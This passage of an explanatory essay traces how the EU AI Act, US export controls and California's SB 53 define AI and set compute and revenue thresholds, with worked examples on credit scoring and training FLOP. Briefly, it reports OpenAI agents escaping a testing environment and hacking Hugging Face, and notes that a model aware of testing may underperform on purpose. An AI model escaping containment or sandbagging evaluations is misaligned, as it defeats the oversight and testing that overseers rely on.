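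The Council narrowed the article's definition, apparently dropping statistical approaches, but restored much of the deleted list in a recital explaining machine learning. The recital gave logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods as examples. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, welcomed the narrower definition.

The European Parliament voted on its own text, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), on 14 June 2023. It dropped the Commission's list of techniques and followed the OECD's wording, defining an AI system as a machine-based system, designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, that could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions "for explicit or implicit objectives". This definition did not require learning or reasoning, so it was at least as broad as the Commission's.

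In November 2023, while Parliament and Council were negotiating, the OECD revised its definition. It removed the requirement that people define the objectives, since a system can learn goals from its training data that nobody wrote down. It added "content" to the outputs, which covers text and images from generative models. It also stated that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The EU used nearly all of this in the final Act, adopted in 2024, which also states that an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it can, but need not, go on learning while in use.

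The definition now depends mainly on the verb "infers". According to a recital, AI systems can derive models or algorithms from data, unlike software that follows "rules defined solely by natural persons". The recital includes machine learning and knowledge-based approaches among the techniques that make inference possible.

This change removed the power to update the definition along with the list of techniques. The final Act gives the Commission delegated powers over many matters, but not over the definition of an AI system, and it omits the implementing acts that the Council had wanted. The Commission can publish non-binding guidelines, but changing the definition takes a new law. That is a reasonable trade-off if a definition that names no techniques never needs much updating, but lawyers and companies almost immediately began arguing about what it covers.

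### A credit score through each version

Suppose a bank wants to estimate whether applicants for a loan will fail to repay it, and uses logistic regression, a statistical method that banks have used for decades. Its software goes through the records of past loans and finds the weights that fit the recorded repayments and defaults best. The result might be:

- z = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments in the last two years) + 2 × (share of credit limit in use)
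- probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

For an applicant who missed two payments and uses half the credit limit, z is −0.4 and the probability of default is about 40 per cent. For one who missed none and uses a quarter of the limit, z is −2.5 and the probability is about 8 per cent. Once the computer had found the numbers 3, 0.8 and 2, anyone with a calculator could apply the formula.

| Text | What decides the matter | Is the credit score AI? |
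|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Use of a listed technique, including statistical approaches | Yes |
| Council, December 2022 | Machine learning, with logistic regression as a named example | Yes |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Some autonomy and an output such as a prediction | Yes |
| Final Act, 2024 | Ability to infer how to generate the output | Probably yes, because the weights come from data |
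| Commission guidelines, February 2025 | Whether the software goes beyond "basic data processing" | Apparently not |

Under the final Act, the same formula could count as AI or not, depending on how its three numbers were chosen. If a committee of bankers chose them from experience, people alone would have defined the rule and the score would not be AI, though an applicant would see no difference.

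In 2024, the European Commission held a consultation on its guidelines to the EU's definition of an AI system. According to Linklaters' *AI know it when AI see it*, the consultation asked for examples of simple software to leave out. The guidelines, published in February 2025, list "linear or logistic regression methods" among the examples of what the definition does not cover. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that an outside party had requested this exclusion.

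The passage is hard to follow. Read strictly, it excludes systems that speed up or approximate established methods such as regression, which a credit score does not do. The explanation that follows seems to exclude regression itself, on the ground that such models can infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". But the guidelines then describe basic data processing as software that follows fixed, human-programmed rules without learning at any stage. The bank's software learned its weights.

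Other examples in the guidelines also conflict. The Commission counts search methods as AI techniques but excludes a chess program that chooses moves by minimax, a classic search method from early AI research. It accepts expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI but later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no "obvious underlying logic" in the examples, though it predicted that companies would welcome the one about regression. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argued that logistic regression falls within the Act's definition. The Commission still left the passage unchanged when it formally adopted the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) that July.

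The Commission treats the fact that people have used software "in consolidated manner for many years" as one sign that it is merely basic data processing. This makes a technique's age a proxy for its simplicity, but complex techniques such as neural networks will also become old. The Commission has come close to making a legal test out of a complaint that Krafft and colleagues quote from John McCarthy, who coined the term artificial intelligence: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore".

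The classification matters because the Act treats assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so providers of AI systems that do this must manage risks, check data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. If regression is exempt, a bank that switches from a neural network to the formula above could drop these duties while deciding the same loans with the same biased records. However, a formula with three numbers is far easier to inspect than a neural network, and other laws still apply. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, for instance, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can be an automated decision under the GDPR if lenders rely on it heavily.

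Only the Court of Justice can settle the question. A delegated act would at least have given lenders a binding answer in the meantime.

### The premise that every system has a purpose

Most of the argument in 2021 was about which software the proposed AI Act should cover. The proposal also assumed that the company supplying an AI system knows what the system is for, a deeper technical premise that drew less attention at first. Under EU product safety law, a manufacturer likewise decides that a machine is a saw or a lift, and that purpose determines which tests it must pass. The AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends for the system, and this purpose largely determines whether the system is high-risk.

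The premise that an AI system has a single purpose suits a program that sorts job applications or reads X-rays, but not a language model that can do both and also write poems and computer code. OpenAI had opened its GPT-3 model to outside developers in 2020, so the premise was already false for at least one well-known product when the European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act. Such models were still a small business then, so it is understandable that the drafters did not design the law around them.

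Governments noticed the gap before most of the public did. The Council's text of 25 November 2022, dated five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, has a separate title on "general purpose AI systems", which can serve many purposes and may become part of someone else's high-risk system. Some of the high-risk requirements would apply to them, but only after the Commission had carried out an impact assessment and specified how in an implementing act.

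According to one comment to the Council of the EU on an earlier draft, a provider cannot judge how much its system will influence a decision without knowing where customers will use it, so it may not know during development whether it has to comply. BusinessEurope took the other side and complained that regulating general-purpose AI broadly "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". Both objections start from the fact that, if risk depends on use, a product without a fixed use has no definite level of risk. One can conclude either that its maker should have duties anyway or that only its users should.

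By June 2023, with ChatGPT in wide use, Parliament had added duties for the makers of "foundation models". The final Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models that requires their makers to give technical information to companies that build on them. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks to society. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

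Lawmakers thus added a second set of rules without changing the premise. A chatbot still becomes high-risk only when somebody gives it a high-risk purpose. A company that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants takes on the duties of a provider, even if it did not build the model and cannot see how it works. The model's maker must provide information to help, but this division of labour assumes that a company can check a system it did not build for a particular use from the outside.

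The final definition of an AI system reflects some awareness of the problem, because it distinguishes a system's objectives, which may be implicit, from its intended purpose. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a company's virtual assistant. Its objective may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a certain department with certain tasks.

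### Definitions copied from law to law

Legislators tend to reuse existing definitions. In 2012, before Nevada had changed its own statute, Florida and California passed laws on driverless cars with lists of excluded driver aids very similar to Nevada's, from blind spot assistance to "traffic jam and queuing assistance". They avoided Nevada's error because they copied the agency's corrected wording instead of the 2011 definition.

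American federal law has two main definitions of AI, which come from different sources. The first, in a defence spending act for 2019, is a list that includes systems designed to "think or act like a human" and systems designed to "act rationally", which is recognisably Russell and Norvig's scheme. An executive order of December 2020 on the government's own use of AI adopted this definition by reference. The second, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, is the OECD's 2019 definition with some added detail about how a system perceives its surroundings. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the second definition, and so did President Trump's January 2025 order, which otherwise set out to reverse Biden's policy.

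The OECD dropped the phrase "human-defined objectives" from its definition of artificial intelligence in 2023, but the US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which had copied the phrase, still contains it. The damage is probably slight, since somebody always chooses what to train a system for and a court could treat that choice as the human-defined objective. A copied misconception about something more consequential would be just as persistent.

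State legislatures that acted later started from the OECD's revised wording. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, covers any machine-based system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs", and Texas used nearly the same wording in 2025. California put a close variant into several of its codes at once. This helps companies, which can largely apply the same test to a product in many places. Copying a general definition is also safer than copying a list of techniques, which would go out of date everywhere at the same time.

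Colorado's law shares wording with the EU's and had the same problem of breadth, but the legislature handled it differently. The law exempts calculators, databases, spreadsheets and other everyday software from the high-risk category, unless the software makes, or is a substantial factor in making, an important decision about someone, such as whether to grant a loan. Under that test, the bank's credit score would be high-risk however simple its formula. The test seems to suit a law about unfair decisions better than an exemption for old statistical methods would, and the legislature could write it without deciding what separates statistics from AI.

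The OECD wrote its definition of AI for a recommendation to governments, which imposes no fines, so vagueness at the edges does little harm there. When legislators copy the definition into a law, companies need to know whether the law covers their systems, and the definition does not settle borderline cases.

### The 2026 postponement

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, alongside its changes to the cookie rule. National ambassadors approved a deal with Parliament on 13 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July and came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

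The deadline for high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for employment and education, is now 2 December 2027. The National Law Review notes that these also include systems for credit assessment. The deadline for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

The recitals give administrative reasons. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the procedures for checking products, and this made compliance more expensive than lawmakers had expected. The legislators had misjudged how fast institutions would work. They did not cite a mistaken idea of AI as a reason, and they left the definition of an AI system unchanged, with no new power to update it.

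The definition of "safety component", which helps decide whether AI inside a product is high-risk, did change. According to the recitals, the 2024 wording was unclear and risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the danger justified. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Functions that only assist users, improve performance or add convenience do not qualify, much as Nevada's legislature had excluded parking aids. But the rest of the old definition remains, so a component still counts if its failure would endanger people, whatever its maker intended.

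The same law goes further beyond intended purpose in a new ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe connects the ban on "nudification" with the scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok. A ban limited to systems intended for such images would have missed general image generators that also produced them, so legislators included systems for which this is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless the provider has taken reasonable safety measures.

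The duty to train staff also changed. The 2024 Act had required every provider and user of an AI system, even a harmless one, to ensure that its staff understood AI well enough. Because the duty depended on little more than the definition of AI, it was the clearest example of the burden a broad definition could impose. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

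A list of AI technologies has returned in a new annex, which the Commission can update by delegated act. It runs from expert systems to generative AI and ends with a category for emerging technologies "including Agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its use is much narrower than that of the 2021 list. Organisations that check high-risk products use it to state which kinds of AI they are competent to assess, so an outdated entry would do little damage.

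For the bank, the delay may matter more than the dispute over regression. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A private lender that introduces its credit score before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change the design would not have to meet the duties even if the Court of Justice later ruled that logistic regression is AI.

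## Limits set in computing power, from supercomputers to frontier AI models

For the most capable models, the AI Act uses the amount of computation used in training instead of asking what counts as AI. The United States has relied on measures of computing power for much longer. From 1991, its export officials calculated computers' theoretical speed to decide which were too powerful to ship freely.

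### Supercomputers and clusters

The unit was the MTOPS, one million theoretical operations per second, which manufacturers calculated from the design of a computer's processors without running a program. Computers above the limit generally needed an export licence, because the government did not want other countries to use them for designing nuclear weapons or breaking codes.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
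|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| Start of 2001 | 85,000 |

From 1996 the limit depended on the country and the buyer. These later figures are for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

The export limit on computers rose more than 400-fold in about ten years, doubling every 14 months on average. Officials had to keep raising it because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as a supercomputer, pointing out that export rules restricted its sale to dozens of countries. The computer limit was easier to adjust than the 40-bit limit on encryption keys, but each new limit became outdated as quickly as the last.

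The rules also assumed that a powerful computer is a single machine that somebody builds, sells and ships. This was true of the supercomputers of the 1980s. But in 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, at a NASA research centre, linked 16 ordinary PCs through a standard office network and made them share one calculation. Universities soon copied the design, which ran on free software. If a foreign laboratory had bought 100 PCs of 2,000 MTOPS each in 1999, every PC would have been far below the limit, but their combined theoretical speed would have been 200,000 MTOPS, more than twice what the rules allowed even in 2001.

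A cluster comes close to the combined speed of its PCs when the work splits into separate pieces, such as trying every possible encryption key. A simulation of an explosion runs much less efficiently because the state of each region depends on its neighbours, so the PCs spend a lot of time waiting for the network. Clusters were therefore only a partial substitute for supercomputers, but they were good enough for much of the work that the export rules were meant to hinder.

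In December 2000, Congress's auditors reported that the MTOPS measure was outdated and that the government had no effective way to control clusters, but the United States kept the measure until April 2006. Congress had written the unit into a 1997 defence act, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping computers above 2,000 MTOPS to about 50 countries. The president could raise that threshold, but only after reporting to Congress and waiting several months. The Wassenaar Arrangement's control list used the same unit, and its members had to agree on any replacement. Raising the threshold was probably also easier than replacing the unit, since each increase satisfied computer makers for a year or two.

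The replacement, called adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, which scientific simulations need, and gives more weight to processors designed for such work. It distinguishes specialised machines from desktop computers much better than the old measure did. But it is still a theoretical speed, and a limit based on it still can't stop a buyer from assembling a cluster after the parts have arrived.

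### Chips designed to fit under a limit

American officials took account of clusters when they restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. Developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly exchange results. The Commerce Department therefore required a licence only for chips that met two conditions:

- a processing score of at least 4,800, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on
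- connections that can exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips

Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower connections. It did the same with its newer H100 a few months later.

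| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence under 2022 rules | Licence under 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |

The 2022 rules were based on the assumption that a chip with slower connections would be much less useful for training large models. Slower connections are a handicap, but engineers can write software that exchanges less data or times the exchanges better. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so for its V3 model, which it trained on 2,048 H800 chips in about two months in 2024.

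In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition on connections, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. Smaller chips also needed a licence if they scored at least 1,600 and had a high score for their size, so that a buyer couldn't replace one large chip with several small, equally advanced ones. Correcting the rule took a year, while Nvidia had needed about a month to offer a chip that avoided it. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip to avoid the new limit, she would control the redesigned chip the next day.

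Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. It scored only about 2,400, but its memory was faster than the H100's. This suits it to running finished models, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20 and any chip with comparable memory or connection speeds, again adding a measure of data movement eighteen months after removing one. That July it agreed to grant the licences.

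### How lawmakers count training

Limits on training compute apply to the finished model, not the equipment. They are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5,300 chips running for ten weeks, and 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as many chips over the same period. Actual training runs use only part of a chip's theoretical speed, so they need more chips or more time.

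Compute thresholds entered American policy with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No known model had used that much. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU chose a lower threshold, 10^25, in December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The maker of a model above that threshold must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce what the law calls "systemic risk", report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The maker can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

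The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was a reasonable marker for the most advanced models at the time. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, was trained with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, according to estimates used in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25, but only two had passed 10^26.

California used the larger number in September 2025, in a law known as SB 53. The law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), reinforcement learning (in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results) or other material modification. The California Department of Technology has to review the definition every year and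 reproduces it on its website.

Under this wording, a startup's slightly adjusted version of someone else's very large model could count as a frontier model. The law avoids that result by defining a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, the required amount of computation.

The EU counts computation a little more broadly than California does. Under one of the AI Act's recitals, the total covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. California's definition does not mention synthetic data. The counting rules matter for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's capability with a fraction of the computation, and neither text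 clearly adds the larger model's own training to the total.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They give three reasons. Researchers have measured how performance depends on pre-training compute, but not on the combined total. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and at most 14 per cent in the large models they knew of. Many companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep recalculating the total.

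The claim that fine-tuning's share is small was accurate in 2024 but no longer holds for some models, because developers now use far more computation for reinforcement learning. In July 2025 xAI reported that it had trained Grok 4 with about as much computation in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. A rule that ignored the later stages would have missed about half of the total. The two legislatures therefore seem to have made the better choice by counting those stages, even though their totals are harder to calculate.

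Both laws also count all operations equally. A chip can perform many more operations a second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, but each 8-bit operation does less work. The chip export rules correct for this by multiplying speed by the length of the numbers. The AI laws don't, so a company can change its total by changing its number format, without making its model more or less capable.

### Why regulators chose compute

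Lawmakers want to know which models could escape their makers' control, or help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* points out that existing methods cannot interpret the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems, which pushes lawmakers towards proxies and makes it hard to check whether a proxy works.

Heim and Koessler's argument for compute starts from scaling laws. Researchers have repeatedly found that a model's errors in predicting text fall predictably as training compute rises. Models with lower error usually perform better on useful tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. People also rely on capable models more widely, so failures affect more people. These are all only tendencies, and the link between capability and danger is the weakest, since a model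 that is excellent at translation may be no help to a terrorist.

Much of the case for compute thresholds is practical. A company can calculate its compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts, so a regulator can ask for safety measures before the model exists. Cloud companies and others who own the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

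A compute threshold is also harder to evade than the limit on connection speed in the 2022 chip rules. Nvidia lost little by slowing a chip's connections, but a developer that cuts its training compute by nine tenths to stay below a threshold will get a weaker model if it uses the same methods. According to Heim and Koessler, better training methods are a gradual development in the field and not a form of evasion. That may be right about developers' motives, but either way the regulator may not notice a model that falls below the threshold.

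Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They want regulators to use it only as a first filter, to decide which models require notification, testing and risk assessment. The test results would then determine what safety measures a company must take. The computer scientist Sara Hooker was more sceptical in 2024, arguing that compute thresholds would quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that this criticism took too little account of the thresholds' limited role. On that view, a threshold can cover quite a few harmless models, because their makers would only have to do some paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because models below the threshold get no further review.

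### What a sixfold gain does to the line

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If t is the number of years it takes for the compute needed to fall tenfold, then 6^t = 10, and t = log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months. For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today:

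- after 12 months: 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP
- after 15 months: about 10^25 FLOP
- after 24 months: 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. If this rate held, a developer could now, in December 2026, use about 10^25 FLOP to reproduce a capability that barely qualified for regulation when he signed it. Within two years of the signing, the computation needed would be well below the EU's threshold too.

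The 15-month estimate is rough because many improvements work much better in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique saves 10 per cent at 10^20 FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer working well below the threshold may therefore gain less than sixfold a year, and the tenfold fall may take longer than 15 months. Davidson expects the distortion to be small in AI companies' own measurements, because the companies probably repeat them every few months at close to their current scale. Still, a fixed threshold would last only if the rate were badly wrong. Even at threefold a year, the tenfold fall would take about 25 months.

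Heim and Koessler list reasons for moving a computing-power threshold in either direction, so regulators should not necessarily lower it every year. Better efficiency is a reason to lower it, but if tests show that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, regulators should raise it. They should also consider raising it as chips get cheaper and smaller firms start to cross it. Society may also adapt. Once defenders have repaired the software flaws that one generation of models could find, another model with the same skill is less dangerous. The right direction depends on whether a law is meant to cover dangerous models or the newest ones. California's legislature asked for a definition that covers models "at the frontier", whereas the EU's concern is systemic risk, which a model can pose long after better ones have appeared.

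### Frontier models below the line

Anthropic gave the strongest evidence so far that the 10^26 line misses advanced models. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the computation used for Claude models had typically been too high, and that improved algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in capability. The trade news site Radar Digital led its report, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, with the 10^26 figure.

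Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are therefore not frontier models under California's definition, although some were among the best in the world. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports a clarification on social media that the figure includes the training stages after pre-training, so the models fell below the line even with those stages counted. Vladimir Nesov, who follows developers' use of chips closely, replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, to have used more.

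If Nesov is right, the gap in California's law is narrower than it looks. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the compute threshold. Its company-wide duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, then apply however small its other models are. But when it releases a smaller model, it would not have to publish the report required for a frontier model. Only a company that never crossed the threshold would avoid all of these duties, and such a company can now apparently get close to the best models.

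backslashN drew a broader conclusion. Some proposals for international agreements to slow AI development depend on monitoring the large groups of chips needed for training, and these would not work if smaller, unmonitored groups were enough. Nesov answered with an estimate of his own. If the first Claude Fable model needed 3 × 10^26 operations and the newest methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. This is guesswork about secret numbers, but the reasoning is sound: what matters for monitoring is how much computation the most dangerous capabilities need, and those probably belong to the largest models.

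The disclosure also makes it hard to classify the error in California's definition. If leading models still needed more than 10^26 operations in September 2025 and better methods later changed that, the premise became outdated. If some already needed fewer, it was a technical misconception from the start. Developers keep most of these figures secret, so legislators had to rely on outside estimates, and Kaplan's remark suggests that at least some of those were wrong.

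Soon after California passed its law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models would fall below the 10^26 threshold. Yet tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far easier to hijack, or to talk out of their safety rules, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Weak safeguards don't prove that a model has abilities dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, but they do mean that an ability well guarded in one model may be easy to misuse in another that the law doesn't reach.

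Newsom made this argument himself in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill covering models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. He objected that a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 figure. His objection applies equally to SB 53, though the consequences are milder because that law mainly requires companies to publish and report information.

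Some gaps in the law do not come from the compute limit. When OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, California concluded that the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That threshold depends on the kind of harm an incident causes, so a lower compute limit would not have changed the outcome. The law's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, thinks the governor should have signed SB 1047 instead.

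### Too many models above the line

While some of the best models fall below 10^26, more and more others are passing both lines. Kumar and Manning forecast how many will have done so by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Models by end of 2028 (median) | Range with 90 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They first projected the world's total AI computing, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40 per cent of it would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent into training models for release in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training computing among large and small models in the proportions they had found for 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about nine tenths of it.

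The forecast is not an estimate of how many models the EU will regulate. Some of the models it counts will never be offered in Europe, and image generators may not count as general-purpose models. The forecast also misses some models, because its database includes only notable ones. It relies on outside estimates of training compute, and if these were as inflated for other companies as Kaplan believes they were for Anthropic, fewer models will pass the thresholds than expected. But even if the estimates are considerably wrong, the number of models above the thresholds would still rise, because developers' budgets keep growing while the thresholds stay fixed.

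A similar dispute concerns a federal safety bill drafted by Anthropic. The bill would classify models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised President Trump on AI, warned in October 2026 that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He repeated the criticism on 30 November, arguing that the threshold was about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models and that compliance costs would give rich laboratories an advantage over smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

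Both sides have a commercial interest, since Sacks invests in startups and Anthropic is one of the rich laboratories. Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier, and Kumar and Manning's forecast supports his prediction about numbers. His comparison with 10^27 is less convincing after Kaplan's disclosure four days later. If the models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26, they used less than ten times the computation at Anthropic's proposed threshold, and raising that threshold to 10^26 to spare startups would have excluded them. Probably no single amount of computation now separates the most capable models from the rest.

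### Adding revenue

California partly addresses the over-inclusion by adding a company's revenue to the test. A committee first added a threshold of $100 million a year to avoid burdening smaller startups, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The final threshold is $500 million, including the revenue of affiliated companies. Only developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds have to publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers that exceed only the compute threshold publish a shorter report, according to a later Assembly analysis.

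Revenue is easy to check and tracks which companies can afford lawyers and safety staff, but it is a worse proxy for danger than compute because it describes the company rather than the model. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised about $2 billion in 2025 without having a product to sell. If it trained the most capable model in the world, California law would impose fewer requirements on it than on an established rival with a weaker model. The revenue test also can't cover dangerous models that the compute test misses, because it only removes companies from the group the compute test selected.

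California may move away from this design. A group convened by the governor recommended in November 2026 that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the legislature agreed, far fewer duties would depend on whether a model's training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

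### Relative limits and effective compute

Lawmakers could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest one so far, instead of setting a fixed number. Kumar and Manning calculated that such a rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a likely range of 6 to 35. Regulators could plan for that workload, and the threshold would rise automatically as training runs grew.

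If the limit were set relative to the largest model, a company might not know when it started training whether its own model would be regulated, since that would depend on a competitor's secret project. EU financial regulators faced the same difficulty when they considered defining high-frequency traders by comparing them with other firms. A relative limit also removes models from regulation merely because someone has built a bigger one, even though their abilities haven't changed. It doesn't address efficient models either. If the limit were a tenth of the largest training run and one laboratory trained a poor model with 10^28 FLOP, every excellent model trained with less than 10^27 would be exempt.

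Effective compute corrects for efficiency by multiplying the operations a developer used by the improvement in its methods since some base year. If the methods of 2026 are ten times as efficient as those of the base year, 10^25 actual operations count as 10^26 effective ones. This would close the gap shown by the sixfold calculation. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better indicator of risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. Each company would have to work out its own multiplier from experiments, and the result would depend on the size of the models it compared, for the reason Davidson describes. An inspector can check a FLOP count against the chips' records, but to check the multiplier they would need to see the training methods, which developers treat as their most valuable secrets.

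### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. An evaluator can ask a model to find flaws in software or measure how much it helps a novice plan a dangerous experiment. A threshold based on the results would cover a dangerous model trained with little computing power and leave out a large but harmless one.

Such tests can only be run once a model exists, which is too late to decide who must prepare for a dangerous training run. They are also expensive, which is a reason not to require them of every developer, so Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which models must be tested. The tests are meant to correct the compute threshold's mistakes, but a model below the threshold would never be tested.

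Test results also depend on the tester's skill. A model may fail a task with simple instructions but succeed with better ones, more time or access to other software. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model could therefore pass a safety test on release and exceed the threshold a few months later without another large training run. A model that can tell when it is being tested may also perform worse on purpose, but it cannot change the FLOP count of its training.

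### Training loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure, pre-training loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text after the first stage of training. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity, which is easier to picture. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. These commitments would be voluntary, but a legislature could use the same measure.

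Loss automatically accounts for better methods. If one company reaches a certain loss with 10^25 FLOP and another needs 10^26, their models get the same score. The scaling laws also let a company predict a model's loss fairly well before training starts. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he also sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

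Loss doesn't measure reinforcement learning, the stage where models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company that reached a limit on loss could keep improving its model with more reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler's preference for counting only pre-training has the same weakness, but a FLOP total can at least include the later stages, as the European and Californian totals do.

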